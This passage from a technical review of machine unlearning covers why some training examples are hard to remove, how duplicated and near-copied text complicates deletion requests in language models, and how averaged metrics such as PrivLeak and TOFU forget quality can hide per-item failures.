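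For a small two-layer network and artificial data made of signal plus noise, Chang and Khanna prove that noisier data, which the network has to memorize, produce less alignment and so make escape easier. In this theory, unlearning succeeds when the weights leave their starting point, even if they don't end up near a retrained model, so a model that has lost most of its abilities would also qualify. The part about alignment does agree with the entanglement experiments, because forget and retain sets that pull on the same directions are hard to separate.

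| Study | What counts as success | Which examples are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Accuracy matches a retrained model | Highly memorized ones, except with relabelling |
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy and attack results move far from the original model | Those with lower privacy risk |
| Li and colleagues | The model's answer becomes wrong | Those with low loss in the original model |
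| Chang and Khanna | The weights leave the original minimum | Those aligned with the retain set, often less memorized |
| Rizwan and colleagues | The label's probability moves and test predictions survive | Those whose removal damages other predictions |
| Pan and colleagues | Estimated influence falls below a threshold | Those with high curvature |

Studies disagree about whether memorized examples are easy or hard to remove, mostly because they use different metrics. Removing a memorized example requires a large change in its measured value. Almost any procedure changes that value a lot, but often not enough to reach the target. An example that the model barely memorized starts at its target and should stay there. Memorized examples therefore look easy to remove when a study measures how much the value changed, but usually look hard when it measures the remaining distance to the target.

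The unlearning method explains other differences, since relabelling and SalUn depart from the usual pattern even under the same metric. The conflict over similarity is harder to settle because the two experiments differed in forget set size, similarity measure and definition of success. For a deletion request, the relevant standard is distance from the retrained model, and by that standard the evidence from image classifiers favours the view that memorized examples are harder for most methods to remove.

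### A theory based on gradient norms

These experiments don't explain why some examples take more work to unlearn than others. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) derive an explanation for one procedure, noisy fine-tuning. Each of the T training steps follows the gradient on a random batch of data and adds random noise. Unlearning takes k more of these steps on the retain set alone.

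The argument needs a way to measure how different two distributions of models are. It uses the Rényi divergence, which for a number α greater than 1 is

D_α(μ‖ν) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_ν[(μ/ν)^α]

Here μ is the distribution of unlearned models, ν is the distribution of retrained models, and E_ν is an average over ν. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows when some models are much more likely under μ than under ν. A small enough value implies the kind of (ε, δ) guarantee defined at the start.

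The derivation then has four steps.

1. **Bound the effect of one training step.** An example can influence a step only if it is in the batch, and then only through its gradient. If the length of that gradient (its norm) is small compared with the added noise, an observer can hardly tell whether the example was there.
2. **Add up the steps.** A weighted sum of these contributions over the whole of training gives the example's privacy loss, P. The divergence between models trained with and without the example is at most P.
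3. **Follow the fine-tuning.** Noisy training on the retain set draws any starting distribution towards the same long-run distribution. The remaining difference shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.
4. **Combine the results.** After k steps, the divergence from retraining is at most (a·P + b·ε₁)·e^(−ck) + ε₂.

The constants a, b and c depend on α and the training setup, while ε₁ and ε₂ measure how far T steps of training on the retain set are from the long-run distribution. To bring the divergence down to a chosen level δ, it is enough to take

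k ≥ A · ln[(B·P + C·ε₁) / (δ − ε₂)]

steps, where A, B and C are again constants. The number of steps therefore grows with the logarithm of the privacy loss. If ε₁ is negligible, each doubling of P adds the same number of steps, and an example with a thousand times the privacy loss needs only about ten such additions.

Longer fine-tuning does not shrink ε₂, so the formula works only for values of δ above ε₂. Fine-tuning moves the model towards the long-run distribution, but the retrained model used for comparison stopped after T steps and may not have reached that distribution. The procedure does not correct for the unlearned model's k extra training steps.

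The result also rests on assumptions that ordinary practice does not meet. It requires noise at every step, suitable step sizes, and a loss that changes smoothly and at a limited rate as the weights change. It covers removing only one example. The number of steps it gives is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a large privacy loss does not prove that an example is hard to remove.

Existing theory is not precise enough to be useful for groups of examples. One earlier bound gets much looser with each additional example. Sepahvand and colleagues computed another bound and got about the same value for forget sets that took clearly different numbers of steps to unlearn.

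### Testing the theory on ordinary fine-tuning

Privacy loss may no longer rank examples correctly when training adds no noise. Sepahvand and colleagues estimated it from the gradient norms at 35 evenly spaced points in a single training run. For ordinary training, they put a small assumed noise level into the formula, and the ranking depended somewhat on that level. On SVHN, the rank correlation was 0.70 between noise levels of 0.01 and 0.001, but 0.99 between 0.001 and 0.0005 and again between 0.0005 and 0.0001.

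Researchers ranked the training images by privacy loss and formed five forget sets of 1,000: the lowest losses, the highest, and three groups centred on the quartiles and the median. They then fine-tuned the model on the retain set and recorded how long it took to come within 5% of a retrained model. They measured closeness by accuracy on the forget set, a membership inference attack, and a test for traces of deliberately planted noise. Each configuration ran ten times.

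Sets with higher average privacy loss took longer to unlearn, with both noisy and ordinary training. The order was the same with the sparsity method, on SVHN, with a vision transformer in place of the convolutional network, and for sets of 100 and 5,000 images. The differences began to fade at 10,000 images, as expected, since larger sets have more similar averages.

Part of the effect reflects how much there was to remove. If the original model labels all of a set correctly and retrained models label 96% of it correctly, the set meets a 5% accuracy criterion before fine-tuning starts. For a highly memorized set, the initial gap between the original and retrained models is much larger.

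The researchers also matched up the internal units of pairs of models and measured the loss barrier between them, which is the largest rise in loss along a straight line between their weights. Sets with high privacy loss began with a larger barrier between the original and retrained models. After fine-tuning, the barrier was about as low as the one between two separately retrained models.

Privacy loss correlated strongly with measures that need less compute, including the average-confidence proxy that Zhao and colleagues used, but it was better at finding the hardest images. When each measure was used to select the 600, 1,000 or 2,000 hardest images, the set selected by privacy loss took the longest to unlearn.

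These results can be consistent with the weak correlations that Pan and colleagues found, even though average confidence during training also measures how easily a model learns an example. The two studies measure learning differently, but the larger difference is that Pan and colleagues compared individual examples, while these tests compare averages over large sets. If a score has a correlation of only 0.2 with removal difficulty, and both follow a normal distribution, then in a dataset of 50,000 the average difficulty of the 1,000 highest-scoring examples would still be about one standard deviation above that of the 1,000 lowest-scoring, with a random error of less than 0.05 standard deviations. A score could therefore rank five large sets perfectly and still barely predict how hard any one example is to remove. The tests support using privacy loss to rank groups, but leave its accuracy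 for a single deletion request largely open.

### Circuits in language models

The evidence so far comes mainly from image classifiers. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) look inside language models for signs that an example is hard to unlearn. Their method uses circuits. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components that matter most for a particular prediction. To find one, they estimate how much altering the signal along each connection would change the output, and keep the connections with the largest effects.

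They then compare each example's circuit with two reference circuits, one from examples that are easy to unlearn and one from examples that are hard. If s_E and s_H are its similarities to the easy and hard references, the difficulty score is

CUD = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score predicts more resistance to removal. An example with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.4 to the hard one scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

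A developer can compute this score for a new example before unlearning it, which was not possible with the four factors from the single-image study. But the reference circuits do require unlearning. Cheng and colleagues search for the examples with the highest or lowest loss after unlearning, repeat the process with five random seeds, and keep only the easy and hard examples that recur. Privacy loss can be computed without unlearning anything, but it requires checkpoints from the original training run, which someone with only the finished model will not have.

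The main test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, and a language model with about one billion parameters. The researchers replaced the benchmark's usual forget set of 400 items with sets that scored as easy or hard, and kept the methods and their settings the same. They measured success as 100 minus the percentage of word overlap between the model's answers and the original ones. Averaged over four methods, success was 57.8 for the usual set, 61.1 for the easy set and 43.7 for the hard set. The size of the change depended on the method. The hard set lowered success by 18.3 points for the method NPO, while the easy set raised it by only 0.3 for UNDIAL.

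Easy items relied more on connections in the early and middle layers, while hard items relied more on connections close to the output. For example, one link between the third and seventh feed-forward layers appeared in 47% of easy circuits and 23% of hard ones. The score had almost no correlation with text length (−0.02), so it is not simply a measure of length. These results are correlational, and the researchers did not change a circuit to see whether the item became easier to remove.

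As in several of the image studies, the success measure also doesn't account for how a retrained model would behave. Word overlap falls as the model's answers move away from the originals, whether or not a retrained model's answers would have moved as far. An item with a predictable answer may look hard to remove because a model that had never seen it would give a similar answer. The hard reference examples are those with a low loss after unlearning, so the score and the test share this bias.

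The items in a forget set can also change which method looks best. *OFMU* (2025) repeated a TOFU test with five random forget sets and found that the ranking of methods could change between sets. An item's difficulty was more strongly correlated with damage to the rest of the model under gradient ascent (rank correlation 0.71) than under the paper's own method (0.29).

Difficulty scores for language models also disagree about individual items. Cheng and colleagues compared their score with an earlier one, Memory Removal Difficulty, which rates an item as hard if small random changes to the weights barely affect its probability. Across all TOFU items, the correlation between the two scores was −0.27, so items rated hard by one were slightly more likely to be rated easy by the other.

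## What happens when an item has copies in the training data?

The difficulty scores described so far treat each example as if it appeared only once in the training data, but text from the web often appears many times, in quotations, reposts and mirrored pages. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found millions of passages with ten or more copies in each of two widely used web collections, even though the collections' developers had already removed duplicate pages. Copies affect both how strongly a model memorizes a text and what it means to remove it.

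### How repetition makes text easier to extract

Each time training reaches a copy of a passage, it adjusts the weights to make the passage's tokens more likely. These gains multiply across tokens. If every token's probability rises from 80% to 90%, a 50-token continuation becomes about 360 times more likely.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-Neo models with passages that occur 2 to 900 times in their training data, the public dataset The Pile. The share of passages that the models completed word for word rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added a similar number of percentage points. With a 150-token prompt, a 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of the passages that had 100 copies.

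Kandpal and colleagues instead let models generate text freely and counted how often training passages appeared in it. A passage with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one, so the rate grew roughly with the cube of the number of copies. They also tested a model whose developers had removed repeated passages of 50 tokens or more before training, and it produced about one-twentieth as much training text. An earlier paper, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), had reported a tenfold reduction.

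Both 2022 studies relied on copies already in the data, so they could not fully separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the kind of text people repeat. For example, Carlini and colleagues found that models from another family, T5, memorized passages with about 140 copies more often than passages with slightly more, apparently because the first group was mostly blank space.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by choosing at random which texts to insert into the training data and how many times. The table shows how well a simple membership inference attack that uses only the loss detected the inserted texts in a model with 8 billion parameters. Each figure is the probability that the attack ranks a random inserted text as more likely to have been in the training data than a random text that was not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

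| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The effect of copies depends on their number, the size of the training data, and when they appear in training. The same number of copies had less effect when the training data grew from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens. In smaller models, texts inserted only during the first quarter of training had left no measurable trace by the end. In these models, texts inserted only during the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run.

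Many extraction tests check only the continuation a model produces by taking the most likely token at each step. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) found that these tests can miss text the model would produce after repeated attempts, and that they miss more of it when the text has more copies in the training data.

### An item that appears three times

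Suppose a private letter appears three times in the training data: on the writer's website, in a forum post and in a web archive. The table gives invented rates at which models complete a passage from the letter word for word, by the number of copies they trained on.

| Copies in training | Rate of exact completion |
|---|---|
| 3 | 95% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0 | 2% |

The memorization score compares models trained with and without one example. For the website copy, the score is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, and the same is true of the other two. By this measure the model has barely memorized any of the three, although it knows the letter by heart. Removing all three lowers the rate by 93 percentage points, far more than the 6 points that the individual scores add up to. The near-identical stock-option notices in the news collection described earlier had low scores for the same reason. (A later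 section describes datamodels, which can estimate the effect of removing several related examples together.)

Suppose the writer asks for the website copy to be removed. A model retrained without it is still trained on the other two copies and completes the passage 93% of the time, so 93% is the target. The original model's rate is already within two points of that. A developer could therefore leave the model unchanged and pass almost any comparison with retraining, even though the model still recites the letter.

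The target also determines whether a result counts as over-forgetting. If an unlearning method lowers the rate to 2%, the same model is 91 points below the target for removing one copy but exactly at the target for removing all three.

The example assumes that two copies are enough for the model to learn the letter almost perfectly. When memorization is weaker, removing a single copy can have a large effect. If the rate at which the model generates the letter grows with the cube of the number of copies, going from three copies to two reduces that rate by about 70%. *Data Duplication* (2025) reports a related problem in image classifiers, where an attacker can plant copies that undermine removal even when the developer retrains from scratch.

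### Unlearning repeated text in a translation model

Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, varied how often a model saw certain training examples, then tried to unlearn them. They trained a 220-million-parameter model to translate between English and German, using about 4.6 million sentence pairs plus six small forget sets. Three of these sets each contained 512 random strings of ten letters and digits, which are out-of-distribution because they are unlike the rest of the data. The other three each contained 512 ordinary sentence pairs, which are in-distribution. In each group, the model saw one set once, one 10 times and one 100 times. They also trained a reference model without any of the six sets.

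The unlearning method was gradient ascent on one forget set at a time, for 16 steps. To measure the result, the researchers compared the loss L on an item x with the losses on n similar strings r₁, …, rₙ that neither model had seen:

g(x; θ) = (1/n) · Σⱼ L(θ, x) / [L(θ, x) + L(θ, rⱼ)]

exposure(x) = log₂ E[g(x; reference model)] − log₂ E[g(x; unlearned model)]

E is an average over training runs. The value of g is about one half when the model assigns x about the same probability as the unseen strings, and it approaches zero when the model has memorized x. An exposure of zero therefore matches the reference model, a positive value indicates under-forgetting, and a negative value indicates over-forgetting.

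Unlearning random strings hardly affected translation quality, but after 16 steps their average exposure was still above 1, so g was less than half its value in the reference model. When ordinary sentences were unlearned, their exposure fell quickly, but translation quality fell too. The reference model translated about as well as the original, so the unlearning method caused this damage, not the absence of the data. The losses on the unlearned sentences were also distributed differently from those in the reference model. Stopping earlier, once average exposure fell below a chosen threshold, brought the two distributions closer.

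Baluta and colleagues also compared each sentence's memorization with its difficulty. Memorization is how much the sentence's log-probability increases when it is in the training data. Difficulty is the sentence's loss in the reference model, meaning how hard it is to predict without having seen it, not how hard it is to remove. Memorization and difficulty were weakly correlated for sentences seen once and strongly correlated for those seen 100 times.

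Much of the strong correlation probably follows from the definitions. Apart from the order in which the averages are taken,

memorization ≈ difficulty − loss in the original model.

If a hundred repetitions bring the original model's loss close to zero, memorization and difficulty are almost equal. After a single exposure, the original model's loss is still large and varies between sentences, so difficulty is a poor predictor of how much the model memorized. A developer could therefore use a reference model's loss to estimate how much unlearning has to raise the loss on heavily repeated text, but not on text that appeared once. Among the ordinary sentences, the more difficult ones could be unlearned with slightly less damage to translation, partly because they were less prone to over-forgetting.

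Unlearning also affected sentences outside the forget set. The researchers used the reference model's embeddings to find about 420 training sentences similar to those they were removing. Exposure fell for these sentences too, although the unlearning method never used them. For similar sentences that had not been in the training data, exposure changed very little, by at most about 0.1, but they had little exposure to lose. A tester who checks only new sentences could therefore miss these side effects.

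The experiment used a small translation model and a method that does not train on the retain set. Such training might have limited the damage. Wei and colleagues found a similar problem with three other methods in their 8-billion-parameter model. They tried to remove half of the texts that had 256 copies and keep the other half. All three methods also weakened the model's memory of the half it was supposed to keep.

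### Near-copies, paraphrases and translations

Copies in real training data often differ slightly. In *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), almost 30% of the repeated passages examined in The Pile had at least one other version with no more than four tokens changed, and 10% of them had as many of these near-copies as exact copies. Carlini and colleagues counted exact copies in the same collection, so their counts understate how often the models saw some of the passages.

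A later paper, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), measures how much near-copies contribute. The researchers inserted canaries, 100-token texts written for the test, into the training data of four language models with one to three billion parameters. They then added altered versions of each canary and worked out how many exact copies would have made it equally detectable.

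| Altered version | Value relative to one exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

If these contributions are additive, a letter with one exact copy and four versions that each differ in 10% of their tokens counts as at least 1 + 4 × 0.60 = 3.4 exact copies. Deleting the exact copy still leaves the equivalent of at least 2.4.

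Paraphrases contributed little to memorization of the original, though those that shared more of its wording contributed more. A version with ten tokens replaced by random ones, which spoils the meaning, still contributed 0.54 times as much as an exact copy. This suggests that memorization of exact wording depends mostly on repeated wording.

Models can learn facts from paraphrases as well as from exact copies. Wei and colleagues trained models on many paraphrases of the same invented biographies, and the models could still supply personal details about the people described. When the question gave only a person's name, the larger model did better after training on many paraphrases than after training on the same number of exact copies. However, training on paraphrased exam questions did not enable the model to answer the originals. A developer who deletes every literal copy of a biography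 may therefore stop the model from reciting it but leave the model able to answer questions about the person.

Neither study measured the effect of translations. A translation shares few tokens with the original, so it probably adds little to the model's memory of the wording, but it could teach the model the same facts.

Finding near-copies is harder than finding exact ones. Developers can find exact strings with an index, and they commonly remove repeated passages of at least 50 tokens before training. Shilov and colleagues looked for near-copies in SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies, scanned 5% of the collection and extrapolated to the rest. On average, each passage had about 3,000 further versions within 10 edits and more than 20,000 within 50 edits.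 Even after a simulated search for shared 50-token strings, about 2,500 versions within 20 edits remained.

The researchers picked these passages because they had many copies, and a typical private letter would have far fewer. Finding the copies of one text for a deletion request is also easier than removing all duplicates from a collection, because it requires comparing only that text with everything else, rather than comparing every pair of passages.

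### Choosing a forget set for songs and books

Unlearning experiments usually start with a known forget set, but a songwriter who wants a model to stop reproducing a song can't be expected to list the documents that contain it. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, built the CleanSlate benchmark to test the step of identifying the forget set. It contains 4,616 songs from the American charts, 50 books, and questions about their content.

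The documents that may support a song are widely scattered. The researchers found text from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training collection, and elsewhere in a computer program and a restaurant review. Some of a song's text can also appear in documents older than the song. About 20% of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched, in seven-word strings, a collection assembled before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

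For each model, Jha and colleagues requested the removal of 50 works that it could partly reproduce. They built forget sets by searching two collections, either for documents with similar keywords or for exact matches. As a test of the best possible search, they also built one directly from the passages they would later use to measure success. They then applied three unlearning methods:

- **SimNPO** lowers the probability of the text in the forget set.
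- **UNDIAL** trains the model on its own predictions after reducing the scores of the tokens to be forgotten.
- **RMU** disrupts the model's internal representation of the forget set.

The table shows averages over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the percentage reduction in extractable passages, first for the works requested for removal and then for works that nobody asked to remove.

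| Forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, main training collection | 10.5 / 18.7 | 98.2 / 83.5 | 32.8 / 35.5 |
| Keyword search, late-stage training collection | 6.8 / 20.1 | 92.9 / 86.5 | 37.4 / 48.2 |
| Exact matches, late-stage training collection | 7.9 / 20.6 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 |
| Test passages themselves | 100 / 84.9 | 100 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 |

With SimNPO, replacing the searched documents with the test passages raised suppression from about 10% or less to 100%. With UNDIAL, the searched documents already suppressed most of the requested text. No combination was selective, because strong suppression always came with a large loss for other songs and books.

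Few users would miss a model's ability to recite other songs, so the effect on general abilities may matter more. This effect also depended on the forget set. UNDIAL left the average score on six general benchmarks unchanged when it used the test passages, but lowered it by 5.3 percentage points when it used the documents found by keyword search in the late-stage collection. RMU lowered the average by 12.7 to 20.5 points with the searched documents and by 5.9 with the test passages. SimNPO did less damage with the searched documents, lowering the average by less than one point, compared with 5.1 with the test passages.

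These comparisons are limited because the forget sets differed in size, so some models received many more updates than others. The collections belong to the Olmo 3 family and only approximate the other models' training data. There was also no retrained model for comparison. A model that had never seen "Red Terror" might still complete the lines from the 1910 poem, so reducing extraction to zero could be over-forgetting.

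### What a deletion request has to specify

If the writer of the letter asks only for the website's record to be removed, the developer knows that the forget set is that one record. The correct comparison is a model trained on everything else, including the forum post and the archived page, and that model may still reproduce the letter.

A request for all copies is closer to what the writer probably wants, but it requires a cutoff for how different a version can be and still count as a copy. The developer needs to state this cutoff because it determines what the retrained model leaves out, and therefore the target value. A search can also miss versions within the cutoff. Some copies may lawfully stay, for example if a newspaper quotes the letter and the exception for freedom of expression applies. The target then has to come from models that still train on the newspaper's version.

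The writer may instead want the model to lose information in the letter, such as a diagnosis. The forget set would then have to include paraphrases, translations and documents that reveal the diagnosis indirectly, and no search can show that the set is complete. Prompting the model with the letter's opening words would not be an adequate test, because the model could fail to continue the letter and still answer a question about the writer's health. A music publisher, by contrast, may want the model to lose the ability to reproduce a song's lyrics but still be able to describe what the song is about.

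## What do averaged scores hide?

Even when a developer has defined the forget set correctly, unlearning can remove some of its items well and others poorly. Most papers report only a few numbers for the whole set. Each number combines the results for individual items differently, so each can hide different failures.

### Equal accuracy on different items

Researchers often compare the unlearned and retrained models by their forget-set accuracy, either alone or as part of a composite score. For example, *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the tug-of-war score to compare methods that remove a whole class of images.

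Suppose a forget set contains 100 images, and the unlearned and retrained models each label 60 of them correctly.

| | Retrained model right | Retrained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model right | 40 | 20 |
| Unlearned model wrong | 20 | 20 |

The unlearned and retrained models each classify 60 images correctly, so the accuracy gap is 0 and the forget-set part of the tug-of-war score is a perfect 1. But they disagree on 40 images. The 20 that only the unlearned model gets right may be under-forgotten, and the 20 that only the retrained model gets right may be over-forgotten. The score would be the same if the models disagreed on as few as 0 images or as many as 80.

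Unlearning may not have caused all 40 disagreements, because two retrained models with different seeds also disagree. If such pairs typically disagree on 30 of the 100 images, 40 is only slightly worse. A fairer comparison uses several models of each kind. Let dᵢ be the share of unlearned models that label image i correctly, minus the share of retrained models that do. Then

|(1/n) Σ dᵢ| ≤ (1/n) Σ |dᵢ|.

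The left side is the accuracy gap and the right side is the average error per image. A large accuracy gap therefore means that some images have large errors, but images can have large errors even when the gap is zero.

### How attack scores cancel out

The accuracy of a membership inference attack is also an average, taken over removed and never-seen items. Another common score is the AUC, the measure used in the *Hubble* experiment, which is how often the attack ranks a removed item above a never-seen one. PrivLeak compares this figure with the one for a retrained model:

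PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

If the AUC is 0.60 for the unlearned model and 0.50 for the retrained one, PrivLeak is 0.2. The goal is zero. Positive values indicate under-forgetting, and negative values indicate over-forgetting. Some papers reverse the sign and multiply by 100.

PrivLeak can detect over-forgetting if most of the removed set is over-forgotten, but under-forgetting and over-forgetting cancel each other out. Suppose half the removed items have a lower loss than every never-seen item, and the other half have a higher loss than every never-seen item. An attack that treats low loss as a sign of membership ranks the first half above all the never-seen items and the second half below them, so its AUC is 0.5. If the retrained model's AUC is also 0.5, PrivLeak is zero, even though an observer could identify every removed item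 from its loss.

The forget quality score in the TOFU benchmark could detect this kind of failure. For each question, it compares the model's probabilities for wrong answers with its probability for a paraphrase of the right one. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then checks whether these ratios have the same distribution in the unlearned and retrained models. Forget quality is the p-value of that test, so a value near 1 means the test found no difference, and a tiny value means the distributions clearly differ.

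But the test does not compare the two models question by question. If the unlearned model has the same values as the retrained model, but with two questions' values swapped, the distributions are identical and the score is a perfect 1. The score also depends on the number of questions, because a test with few questions often misses real differences and gives a high p-value.

These scores can conflict for the same model. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tested GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set. On a 3-billion-parameter model, its PrivLeak (multiplied by 100) was −2.4, which is close to ideal, but its forget quality was about 8 × 10⁻¹². Kwon and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their own method. It had the best forget quality in their comparison, with a p-value of about 0.86,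 but its privacy score was only 0.645, while AltPO had a p-value of about 0.18 and a privacy score of 0.955.

### Combining several averages

Many papers combine their metrics with a harmonic mean, which divides the number of metrics by the sum of their reciprocals. One low metric lowers it sharply. For metrics of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.74 and the harmonic mean is 0.30.

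A harmonic mean across metrics penalizes a low score on any one metric, but it can miss failures on individual items. Suppose a method removes 95 of 100 items completely and the other five not at all, and scores 0.95 on each of four metrics. The harmonic mean of those scores is also 0.95. The penalty for low values has no effect on the five failures because each metric is already an average over the items.

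### Scores that cannot register over-forgetting

Some papers treat lower accuracy on the forget set as better, regardless of how accurate a retrained model would be on it. Liang and Li (*Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, 2025) studied models trained far beyond the point where they fit their data, until their accuracy on new images rose again. They removed either 15% or half of the images from two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. A retrained model would still learn both classes from the remaining images, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

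In a small convolutional network, SCRUB left accuracy on the removed 15% of images at 25.1% when it started from an ordinary checkpoint, and at 3.7% when it started from one trained for longer. Liang and Li count the lower figure as an improvement. Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%, so 3.7% suggests severe over-forgetting. Test accuracy also fell from 65% before unlearning to 28%. In a larger network, the same scoring rule happened to favour a plausible result, in which SCRUB started from the longer-trained checkpoint and left accuracy at 79.5% on the removed images and 81.9% on the test set.

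Unlearning methods can have the same bias in their training objective. In *OFMU*, an inner step raises the loss on the forget set without a target from a retrained model, and an outer step restores performance on the retain set.

Other scores do use a retrained model but stop counting once the unlearned model reaches its level. Tang and Khanna measure progress on each forgetting metric m as

progress = |m(unlearned) − m(original)| / |m(retrained) − m(original)|, with a maximum of 1.

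Suppose the original model reproduces 90% of a passage's words and a retrained model reproduces 30%. An unlearned model that reproduces 60% scores 0.5, and one that reproduces 30% scores 1. A model that reproduces none would score 1.5, but the cap lowers this to 1, so it ties with the model that matches retraining. The cap applies after averaging over items, so over-forgetting on some items can offset under-forgetting on others.

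In Tang and Khanna's results on MUSE-News, a benchmark for removing news articles, adding their proposed training term to GradDiff raised the overall score from 0.476 to 0.563. PrivLeak went from −87.8 to +99.7. A positive value means over-forgetting in this paper, so the model went from under-forgetting to over-forgetting while its overall score improved. Tang and Khanna report PrivLeak separately and attribute this result to the fixed weight they gave the new term. A lower weight brought PrivLeak through zero.

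### Equal averages, unequal detection

In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) found two unlearning methods that have similar scores on most averages but leave different numbers of items detectable. They tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with RULI, a per-example attack. The forget set mixed vulnerable images, which an attack on an ordinary trained model had reliably identified, with protected images, which it had not.

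| Result | GA+ | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-set accuracy gap from retraining | 7.75 points | 7.5 points |
| Attack accuracy on vulnerable images | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Attack AUC on vulnerable images | 76.2% | 73.5% |
| Vulnerable images detected at 1% false positives | 22.75% | 8.53% |
| Protected images detected at 1% false positives | 0% | 0% |

Judged by the accuracy gap, SCRUB and GA+ (gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on the retain set) are almost equally close to retraining. The attack's accuracy on the vulnerable images is also nearly the same for both. At a low false positive rate, however, the attack detects more than two and a half times as many vulnerable images after GA+ as after SCRUB.

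The results also depended on the choice of forget set. When all the removed images were chosen at random, the attack detected 7% of them after GA+ and 3% after SCRUB. A test on random images would have greatly understated the risk to the vulnerable ones, especially under GA+.

The exact detection rates are uncertain because they come from one training and unlearning run. There are also only about 200 never-seen vulnerable images, so a 1% false positive rate amounts to about two images. In another experiment with the same kind of forget set, SCRUB's detection rate averaged 11.8% over ten runs, which is higher than 8.53% but still about half the figure for GA+.

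### Emails with rare area codes

Averages over random forget sets can also hide failures that affect a particular group. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 536,000 Enron emails in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*. The Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, while 484, the code for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once. A random forget set will almost never include an email with a code that rare.

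The researchers fine-tuned language models on samples of the emails and compared three forget sets of equal size:

- **Random** emails that contain phone numbers.
- **Canaries**, which are the same emails with each area code changed to 484 before training.
- **Minority** emails, which are real ones with the rarest area codes.

The canaries isolate the effect of the area code because nothing else in the emails changes. The minority emails show what happens with real data, where emails with rare codes may also be unusual in other ways.

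The full study used three datasets, covering phone numbers, email domains in the Enron data, and the year of judgment in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It tested GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B. The paper counts six unlearning methods, although its tables list seven. All had a similar limit on computation. The study used three attacks, based on the loss, the loss divided by the text's compressed size, and the probabilities of the least likely 20% of tokens.

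The table shows PrivLeak for GPT-2 on the phone-number data with the loss attack. Positive values mean under-forgetting.

| Method | Random | Canaries | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Random relabelling | 0.118 | 0.191 | 0.210 |
| Retraining the last three layers from scratch | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Further training of the last three layers | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.337 |
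| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.183 | 0.271 | 0.327 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |

Every method leaked more on the canaries and the minority emails than on the random emails. Across the whole study, leakage was at least 20% higher for these groups in most combinations of method, attack, dataset and model. The 20% is a relative increase, such as from 0.10 to 0.12.

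Much of the difference existed before unlearning. With no unlearning, PrivLeak was already 49% higher for canaries than for random emails, and after SCRUB it was 50% higher. SCRUB removed about the same small share of the leakage from both groups, so the canaries still leaked more because the model had memorized them more strongly. Retraining the last three layers, by contrast, removed 86% of the leakage for random emails but only 72% for canaries and 64% for minority emails.

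Noisy fine-tuning, which Wei and colleagues recommend as the best balance between privacy and usefulness, also adds noise during the original training. A model trained with that noise but not unlearned already had a PrivLeak of 0.097 on random emails, so unlearning contributed very little to the method's low PrivLeak.

Unlearning sometimes failed in opposite directions on the random and minority sets. On the email-domain data, gradient ascent on GPT-2 over-forgot random emails (PrivLeak −0.279) and under-forgot minority ones (+0.739). On the court cases, gradient ascent with retain-set training on Llama-2 scored 0.024 for random cases, which looks almost perfect, and −0.624 for cases from the rarest years.

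The pattern had exceptions. On the phone-number data, gradient ascent made Llama-2 over-forget all three groups, as measured by the loss attack. The random emails were furthest from the target, at −0.562, compared with −0.430 for canaries and −0.464 for minority emails.

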